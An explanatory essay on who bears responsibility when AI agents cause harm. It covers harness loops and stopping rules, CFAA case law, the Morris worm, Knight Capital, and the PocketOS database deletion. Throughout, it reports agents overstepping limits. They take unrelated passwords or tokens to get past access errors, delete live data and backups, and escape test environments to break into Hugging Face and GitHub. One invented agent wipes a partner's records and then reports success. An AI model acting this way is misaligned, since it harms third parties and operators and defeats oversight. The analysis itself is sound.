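# Who is responsible when an AI agent keeps trying until it does harm

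## How an agent loop works and who takes part in it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a series of steps to pursue a goal. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It needs a second program, called a harness, to edit a file or log in to a server. The harness supplies the model's context (the text it works from), carries out the actions specified in the model's output and controls whether the model runs again. In 2026 several agents damaged or broke into computer systems that nobody had authorized them to touch. Working out who was responsible is difficult because different people had usually written the instructions, built the harness and trained the model.

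In an invented case, a programmer tells a coding agent to "keep trying until the tests pass" and goes to lunch. The agent makes some quick repairs, and all but two of the tests pass. Those two need data from a partner firm's database, and the firm's server returns an access error because nobody gave the agent an account. The agent tries the connection a few more times. Then it searches the project's files, finds an administrator's password that one of the programmer's colleagues left in an old settings file, and logs in. One test still fails because a table has the wrong layout, so the agent rebuilds the table, wiping several thousand of the partner's records. All the tests now pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

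The programmer had set an open-ended goal, one that specifies a result but not the permitted means, the effort allowed or when to give up. The partner's database was outside the task boundary (the systems and actions the agent was authorized to use), but nobody had told the agent where that boundary was. The agent had no account on the server, so the programmer had unknowingly set a task, getting the tests to pass, that it could not complete by permitted means.

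### The loop line by line

Most agents run some version of the five lines below. The notes on the right show who controls each line. The prompt author wrote the goal and instructions, the harness designer built or configured the loop, the model developer trained the model, and the operator is the person or organization running the agent.

```
repeat:
    context = build(instructions, goal, history)  # harness designer, prompt author
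    reply   = model(context)                      # model, trained by its developer
    result  = run_tool(reply) if allowed(reply)   # harness designer, operator
    history = history + reply + result            # harness designer
    if stopping_rule(goal, history): stop         # harness designer, prompt author
```

The model received much more than the six words the programmer typed. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, places before the user's message: general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and any standing instructions the user has saved. A harness can also remove text. When the context nears its size limit, the harness made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, replaces older history with a summary, and Anthropic's documentation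 warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. So even if the programmer had written "stay out of the partner's database", that instruction could have been lost halfway through the run.

In the third line, the model outputs a request for an action and the harness acts on it. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide each step among three layers of software: the model chooses the next action, the harness checks it against policy and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. The harness designer therefore has a lot of control over what the agent does. With Anthropic's tools, a builder can approve some actions in advance, block others outright, or have the agent ask a human first. If the harness blocks an action, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different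 approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

The agent in the example faced that choice, except that its refusal came from a server and not from the harness. The model receives both kinds of refusal as text, which often doesn't show whether the cause is a faulty setting or a deliberate prohibition. A good employee would probably ask which it was, but an agent with nobody to ask has to guess. An instruction to keep trying pushes it toward assuming the setting is faulty.

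*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) makes safety partly the harness's job by definition. A system counts as an agent harness only if it has a loop, tools, some management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. A request in the prompt is not such a control, so on this view, anyone who relies on the prompt alone for the agent's good behavior has left out part of the harness. That is a sensible engineering standard, but a definition can't establish that the model developer is free of responsibility when the missing control would have made a difference.

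### An inner loop and an outer loop

The five lines describe the inner loop, which runs within one session. In Codex, as Bolin explains, it repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. In a short example from Anthropic, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. Longer runs can take hundreds of tool calls.

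This simplest kind of inner loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, whether that message is "all the tests pass" or "I have no access to the database." The program therefore can't distinguish success from giving up. This is no problem for a user who reads the message, but it is a nuisance for someone who wants the work to continue overnight, so builders add an outer loop.

An outer loop is a program that takes over after the model has tried to finish. According to the essay *The Coming Loop* (2026), the program can continue the same session, inject another message, start a fresh session with altered context, or hand the task to another machine. Often a second model chooses among these options. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes an evaluator that checks the user's condition each time the first model tries to stop, and sends that model back to work until the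 condition holds or a set number of turns has passed.

An agent loop may tell a model to continue after it stops because models sometimes stop by mistake, for instance by announcing a tool call and then failing to make it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows for this in its own agent software. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a run continues by default until the model calls a special "submit" tool, and a model that stops without calling it gets a message telling it to proceed. But a model that stopped because it had run out of legitimate things to try gets the same message.

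Suppose the programmer in the example had used an outer loop that checked only whether the tests passed. If the agent had written "I have no access to the database," the loop would have sent it back to work with the same goal and still no access. Responsibility shifts a little in this case, because the model is no longer the only one deciding whether to continue.

### Five ways a loop can end

The condition under which a loop ends is its stopping rule. There are five possibilities, and a harness may use several at once.

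1. Success: a check finds that the goal has been reached. The check may be a test suite, a score or the verdict of a second model. If it looks only at the result, the agent that used the stolen password has succeeded.
2. Failure: the harness concludes that the goal is out of reach, or an error makes it impossible to go on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the second model can return the verdict "impossible", which clears the goal. "Keep trying until the tests pass" contains no such condition.
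3. A spent budget: the run reaches a limit on turns, time or money. These caps are optional in Anthropic's kit for building agents, and without them the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. The company recommends a budget as a default for agents in real use.
4. The agent's request to stop: the model sends a final message, calls a tool that ends the run, or declines to continue. An outer loop can overrule it.
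5. A human's order: someone cancels the run. This depends on a person noticing in time.

People tend to trust budgets too much as protection for others. A budget limits how long an agent works but does not restrict the methods it uses. The agent in the example could have found the password on its fifth step, well within any reasonable cap. Caps are still useful because they reduce the number of things an agent can try after it runs out of legitimate options, but keeping it out of the partner's database requires permissions.

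### Who fills the roles

Four parties affect what an agent does: the prompt author, the harness designer, the model developer and the model. In the invented example, the programmer was both prompt author and operator, a software firm had designed the harness, and an AI company had trained the model. The model chose to take the password from the settings file, and no human made that choice, so the model belongs on the list even if nobody can sensibly blame it.

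The roles were spread about as widely in April 2026, when an agent deleted the live database of the startup PocketOS. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jer Crane of PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In Crane's view, Railway, the company that hosted the data, mattered at least as much. It let a single command erase a storage volume and the backups on it without asking for confirmation.

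In other cases one organization held several roles. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of hacking skills. AISI set the task, ran the agents, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models that misbehaved. Some of the agents' actions affected GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and GitHub users who had no part in the test.

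Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in a separate group of incidents, it had trained the models and run tests built by an outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the partner as Irregular and reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. When two organizations share the harness designer's role, each may believe that the other has secured the test environment.

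OpenAI came closest to holding every role itself. In July 2026, its agents escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models and ran the environment. But the agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a package server made by the software company JFrog, and academics at four institutions had designed the benchmark used in the test, as Willison (2026) points out. It would be strange to hold those academics equally responsible for the result, since they designed the benchmark but didn't run it without adequate containment. A list of everyone involved can only help an investigator decide where to look.

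### Cause, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about what caused the harm. Something usually counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented example that includes almost everything, such as the wording of the prompt, the harness's free access to old files, the model's choice and the colleague's forgotten password. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, tries to narrow the field with a principle from Promise Theory, a theory of how independent actors cooperate. Whoever receives a request and could have declined it is responsible for accepting it. The model could have answered the prompt differently, and the harness could have refused to carry out the model's reply. The principle rightly draws attention to the harness, which is the last checkpoint before text becomes action.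 But Burgess also applies it to the tools at the end of the chain, which makes the partner firm's server responsible for accepting the password. The server could have interrupted the chain, but if responsibility means wrongdoing, this blames the victim.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, what they could have foreseen and what they could reasonably have done instead. The colleague who left the password behind was careless, but hardly to blame for everything that followed. The programmer didn't know about the password but did know that the agent would be working unattended. A harness designer who had seen agents hunt for passwords before would be more to blame than one who had not, even if both shipped identical code and so contributed equally to causing the harm. It is harder to say whether the model deserves blame. Anthropic describes some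 of its models' conduct as reckless, which sounds like blame, but defines the word as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model can fit that definition whether or not it is capable of deserving blame.

Legal responsibility is narrower again, since it concerns who must pay compensation or face punishment under the rules of a particular place. Those rules need a defendant, and a model has no money to pay damages. People who did nothing blameworthy can still be liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, and a contract can move a loss from one company to another. Anthropic called a configuration error in its partner's test environment the "proximate cause" of its incidents, adding that the error exposed a second failure in the models' own behavior. Engineers use "proximate cause" for the nearest fault in a chain, while lawyers use it for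 the limit on which harms a defendant must answer for. A judge could therefore accept Anthropic's whole account of the events and still have to decide whether the legal test was met.

So settling who is responsible in one sense does not settle it in the others. Suppose the software firm's harness, with the same free access to old files, also ran on a thousand other computers that week and did no damage because no passwords happened to be left in those files. There would be no harm to trace on those computers and normally nobody with a claim for damages, but the moral criticism of the design would be the same, because the designer was just as careless in every case.

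## Two older runaway programs: the Morris worm and Knight Capital

American law had to deal with runaway programs long before AI agents existed. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet much faster than he expected. In 2012 software at the stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes making stock trades that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. A court decided the Morris case by looking at what the student had intended. In the Knight case, a regulator relied on the firm's duty to control its software, regardless of intent. Lawyers have tried to apply the intent approach to AI agents, but it works badly when the agent chooses the means itself. A duty to control the software is more promising, though the rule used against Knight covers only brokers and dealers.

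### How the worm got out of hand

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. He gave the worm four ways to get into other people's machines, including guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in two common programs. He wanted it to spread widely but use so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice.

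This plan required one copy per machine, because many copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it. So the worm checked whether each machine already had a copy, and copied itself only if the machine reported none. But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

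Morris had one more safeguard. Shutting down a computer killed the worm on it, and people typically did that every week or two. If one yes in seven produces a new copy, a copy that gets seven yeses before its machine shuts down replaces itself once on average. With more than seven, the number of copies grows, and each new copy searches for more machines. To prevent that growth, each copy had to get no more than about one yes every day or two, and the worm got them far more often. At a hundred yeses per lifetime, each copy would leave about fourteen others. Even if only one yes in seventy had produced a new copy, the number of copies would still have grown, though more slowly.

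Morris released the worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. The internet then had about 60,000 host computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The worm reached thousands of them and disrupted connections for many days (Spafford, *The Internet Worm*). When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

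Morris gave his worm a stopping rule but had the worm sometimes ignore it, because he thought the signal to stop might be false. People who build outer loops for agents do something similar when they send a model back to work in case it stopped by mistake. In both cases the designer decides how often to ignore a signal without knowing how often it will come.

### What Morris had to intend

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The provision he broke covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby does damage costing others at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had meant to get into the computers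 but not to stop anyone from using them.

The wording allowed either reading, so the Second Circuit looked at how Congress had changed it. The 1984 version of the offense used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with the stricter "intentionally" and put that word only before the access, to protect people who accessed someone else's files by accident. A House committee had described the new crime as "malicious damage", which gave Morris some support, but the court treated this as isolated language and upheld his conviction. It held that the government had to prove he intended to gain unauthorized access, but not that he intended to cause harm.

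Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court disagreed because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, and had used the mail program to get in rather than to send mail. Morris didn't choose the individual machines, but the court treated the worm's entries as his own because he had built it to get into other people's computers.

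Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, observed in the *NYU Law Review* that the only defendants to dispute their state of mind in such cases had known that their access was unauthorized but denied wanting to do damage. So the older cases give little guidance on what to do when nobody intended the access, which is the usual situation when an agent breaks in.

Congress has since rewritten the provision. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has three damage offenses:

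| Offense | What the defendant must do on purpose | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program or command | Intended it | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Was reckless about it | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None required | 1 year |

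The two longer terms apply only if the offense caused one of several listed harms, such as a loss of at least $5,000. The last row is closest to what Morris did. A separate offense, (a)(2), covers intentional unauthorized access that obtains information, even if the access causes no damage.

### Whose intent counts when the agent chooses the break-in

The programmer in the invented example only asked for the tests to pass. Responsibility would be fairly easy to assign if the programmer had instead logged in to the partner firm's database and wiped the records by hand.

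The model chose to log in, but a ruling on August 4, 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, makes it hard to base a case on the model's intent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI agent that shops on Amazon's site when a user asks it to. At the hearing, Stockopedia reported, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges didn't answer that question in their opinion. They reasoned that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their view that the agent, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The statute's definition of "person" ends with the words "legal or other entity", so a prosecutor elsewhere could still argue that it covers a model. But it is hard to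 see what a conviction would achieve, since a court can't usefully fine or imprison a model.

If the agent is a tool, someone else did the accessing, and the Ninth Circuit decided that it was the user. How the product worked mattered a lot, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Perplexity's servers analyzed screenshots and sent back directions, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals. They limited the ruling to these facts and were only predicting who would probably win, since the case had not gone to trial.

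The ruling doesn't settle the programmer's case. Perplexity's users had asked the agent to go to Amazon, so whoever accessed the site also intended to, but the programmer never asked the agent to go near the partner's database. A court could find that the programmer "accessed" the database, because the agent ran on the programmer's computer, and still find that the access was not intentional. The Justice Department's rules would also help the programmer. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the moment of access, the facts that made it unauthorized. A programmer who is at lunch doesn't know those facts. A programmer who comes back early, sees in the log that the agent has used a colleague's password and lets it continue is in a much worse position.

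When an AI company tests its own agent, it can't attribute the access to a user, and its own machines often make the connection. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a company might be the one who "accessed" a third party's servers if it communicates with them directly or controls the agent more closely. If the company did access them, the dispute is about its intent.

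Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing about the July break-in at Hugging Face that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like a confession. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element of the crime, which is intent. A company can be guilty through its employees because the law can attribute their intent to it. Corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" means a guilty state of mind). If no employee wanted the break-in, there may be no intent to attribute.

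Some lawyers think recklessness could fill the gap. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company might be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They cite Morris and a 2021 case in which Porsche sent its cars a software update that did unintended damage. But under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris meant to get into those computers and Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, even though neither expected the damage. When an agent leaves its test environment, the company doesn't expect the access either.

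Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. The argument is persuasive about blame and would help someone suing for negligence, but it would help a prosecutor less. Congress chose "intentionally" over "knowingly" in 1986 to make the access requirement harder to meet, and a company can know that its agents sometimes break in without intending a particular break-in.

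Former prosecutors disagree about how existing law applies. Michael Zweiback told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Kiran Raj thought that an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Raj and Bailey have the better reading of the statute's text. As of August, no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues. Prosecutors had filed no charges against OpenAI by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

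In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asks how the Hugging Face break-in differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab", but he doesn't give an answer. The main difference is that the worm didn't escape, because Morris released it into a public network so that it would enter other people's computers. He only misjudged what would happen once it was there.

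Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only someone who has violated the statute, so the same question about intent arises. The U.S. Code bars CFAA claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is the most obvious complaint against a harness designer or model developer. That complaint would have to be brought under ordinary negligence law. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm to other people's computers.

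### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On August 1, 2012, its software ran out of control because of changes that began nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order closing the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), begins its account with the order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

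One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the function once the customer's order was full. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, Power Peg would stop after ten purchases. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, where Power Peg no longer reached it, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

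In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

Before trading began on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg and began sending small orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were full, but that information never reached the router.

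Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some outside investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

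### A duty that comes with access

The SEC didn't need to show that anyone at Knight had intended the trades. In November 2010 it had adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above a preset financial limit. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The duty covers orders that customers send under the broker's identity, so it applies even when someone else wrote the trading program.

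Knight had plenty of controls elsewhere, but they didn't help once the router malfunctioned. The SEC faulted Knight for never comparing the orders leaving the router with those going in, a check that would have exposed the problem quickly. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. The main monitoring screen depended on a person watching it and didn't display the limits. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

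In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an outside consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first case brought under the rule. The order was against the firm alone, not the technician who missed the eighth server or whoever moved the counter in 2005. That seems right, because the firm had decided to run a system in which one person's slip could do this much damage.

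The SEC also criticized how Knight handled an earlier accident. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too. An AI company that responds to a break-in by fixing only the vulnerability its agent used would make the same mistake.

### What carries over to agents

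Both programs had a condition meant to limit them, and in both it failed without anyone noticing in time. Agents can fail this way too, for instance when a harness shortens the history and drops an instruction to stay out of a database. Knight's $2 million limit shows that a budget protects nobody unless reaching it stops the program. It is also unsafe to rely on a human to step in. Morris's warning arrived too late, and Knight's engineers spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it.

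The comparison is weaker for how the harm was done, because the worm and the router followed fixed code and couldn't choose new means. The worm could use only the four ways in that Morris gave it. Knight's router could send far too many orders, but it couldn't search for a password. A prosecutor could therefore learn a lot about what Morris intended by reading his program. But the code of a coding agent's harness may contain nothing about the partner firm's database, because the plan to enter it first appears during the run.

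This also makes the harness designer's job harder. Knight could have written its missing check in advance, because the shares sent out should always match the shares ordered. Nobody can list every wrong thing an agent might try, so it is more practical to limit what the agent can reach, and to put that limit at the last point before its actions affect anyone else, which is where the SEC wanted Knight's controls.

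One advantage of applying a duty like the market access rule to agents is that no court would have to decide what a model intended. The duty would fall on whoever connects the agent to other people's systems, usually the operator or the harness designer. But Knight had a strong reason to be careful even without the rule, because its own loss was about 38 times its fine. In the programmer's case, the partner firm loses the records and the programmer gets a passing test. A rule for agents would therefore need heavier penalties, or compensation for victims, to give operators as much reason to be careful as Knight had.

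## The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. It acted much like the agent in the invented example, but the data belonged to its own operator, a small company using popular commercial products for routine work. Nobody was testing the agent's hacking skills or had switched off its safeguards for such a test.

### Nine seconds and a weekend

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24. PocketOS's founder gave the fullest account in a post on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. Its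 credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

The agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for the deletion too. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

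The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still complaining that Railway couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post of April 27 in which he announced the recovery. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. These accounts are compatible, since Crane was counting from the deletion and Cooper from their conversation. A week later, IANS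 Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) still described significant gaps in the data, which matches Crane's first post but not his later one. The main harm was therefore a weekend of disruption, though it could easily have been much worse.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic to comment.

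### What the agent had been told

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked why it had deleted the database, it produced what he called a confession. It quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them, and an instruction in capitals never to guess. It then listed the principles it had violated.

Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. So the agent may not have broken the exact wording of that rule, though it plainly defeated its purpose. Prohibitions in prompts often fail this way, because the person writing them lists the dangers that come to mind and the agent runs into one that isn't on the list.

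The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can be sycophantic. The agent was answering an upset user who already knew what had gone wrong. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is plausible, but it could have written an equally fluent explanation if the real cause had been different.

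The agent's actions are better evidence. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would have taken a token from an unrelated file and used it for a deletion nobody requested. Confusing the two environments explains why the damage was so large, but the agent had already gone beyond its task by then.

Crane stressed that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules, as vendors tell customers to do. That fairly answers anyone who thinks he should have bought a better model. Anthropic also shares responsibility, because the choice to use the token came from its model. Crane left the model's role for a later post and called the incident a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup system.

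### What Cursor let through

As the harness, Cursor was the last software on PocketOS's side that could have stopped the command. Its documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments (the live systems that customers use), but they did not stop this command.

How much blame Cursor deserves depends on whether someone at PocketOS had set it to run an agent's commands without asking. Crane's post doesn't mention this setting, which Cursor's terms describe as a feature that the user enables. If it was on, PocketOS had given up its chance to refuse the command. If it was off, Cursor let through the kind of command that its guardrails were supposed to catch.

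Cursor had been warned that its agents could ignore instructions. In an earlier case, a user put the agent in the supposedly read-only Plan Mode and typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", but the agent ran destructive commands anyway. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* described this as a violation of the mode's read-only constraint. Crane dates Cursor's acknowledgment of the bug to December 2025, four months before his database was deleted. He concluded that the real limits have to be in the systems the agent connects to. But Cursor could have enforced some limits too, such as blocking connections to any server the task didn't require.

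### What Railway's token and backups allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers couldn't restrict one to certain operations, environments or resources. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that PocketOS had used the broadest type, which reaches everything in an account. Narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

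Railway seems to be right that a token could be limited to one environment, but that might not have protected the database. PocketOS wanted the token for managing web addresses, which usually belong to the live service. A token limited to the live environment would still have worked on the live volume unless Railway also limited which operations it could perform. Abdelwahab describes limits on operations only for outside apps acting on a user's behalf, so Crane's complaint about operations is still largely valid.

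Railway was also inconsistent about deletion. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API (the interface for programs) took effect at once. Railway's staff knew this because another customer had already lost a live database that way. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they had tried to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one through the API, but had picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website, and that the documentation warned that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

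Railway had already built a system for delaying deletions, which Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post. Within days of the PocketOS case, it applied the same delay to deletions through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) began, "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database." Curl is a common program for sending web requests. The quick fix counts against Railway because it suggests that the company could easily have made the change after the first customer's loss.

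Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane objected that a copy which disappears with the original is hardly a backup. But Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had asked for any, so the episode was less destructive than it first seemed. These backups did not help the rental companies on Saturday, when nobody had told Crane that a recent copy existed. Abdelwahab explained that the API deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway now delays deleting backups as well.

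A safer API at one hosting company doesn't protect data kept elsewhere. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a live database with a test one. The backups saved only part of the data.

### Whether the loop mattered

The loop was a cause of the loss in the sense that an agent that stopped at its first error would not have deleted the database. If Cursor had ended the run at the credential mismatch and shown Crane the error, he could have fixed the credentials himself.

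But a coding agent that stopped at every error would be nearly useless, because it uses error messages to find what to fix. It would be more practical for the agent to stop or ask a human when the error concerns access or the next command can't be undone. Either condition would have interrupted this agent. A cap on turns probably would not have, since the agent needed so few.

There is no sign that an outer loop kept prompting the agent to continue. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, quotes a harness message telling the agent not to stop until it had completed its to-do list, but nothing shows that PocketOS's agent received such a message. Crane's post doesn't include the original prompt, so it is hard to say how open-ended the goal was. The incident is therefore poor evidence that long runs or repeated orders to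 continue make agents dangerous. It better supports the claim that one more step can be enough to cause harm when an agent can find a powerful credential.

Railway drew a different lesson in its changelog: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Many people do hesitate, but the customer who lost a database on April 13 had, by their own account, chosen the volume and deleted it personally. Like the agent, the customer was trying to get past an error and misunderstood which data the command would destroy. Agents probably make such mistakes more likely, because they act quickly and will use credentials that an employee would leave alone. But without the 48-hour delay, the mistake did as much harm whether a person or an agent made it.

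### How the contract moves the loss

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Any claim against Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, would have to overcome Cursor's *Terms of Service*. Under the terms as they stood in September 2026, a customer who enables automatic execution accepts all the risks of the code it runs, including data loss. The customer is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature" and has to arrange the safeguards, testing and monitoring. Customers who leave the feature off still bear the risks of using whatever the agent produces.

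The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and they cap Anysphere's total liability at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous six months, whichever is greater. A customer paying $50 a month could recover at most $300, which would cover little of the cost of a weekend spent rebuilding reservations. Companies that negotiated a separate agreement may have better terms.

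Cursor has revised these terms more than once. It added the wording about users bearing all risks in June 2025, according to Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025). In August 2026 it replaced arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). The previous version took effect in January 2026, so it apparently applied to the PocketOS deletion. According to ConductAtlas' summary, that version already made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on the agent's code.

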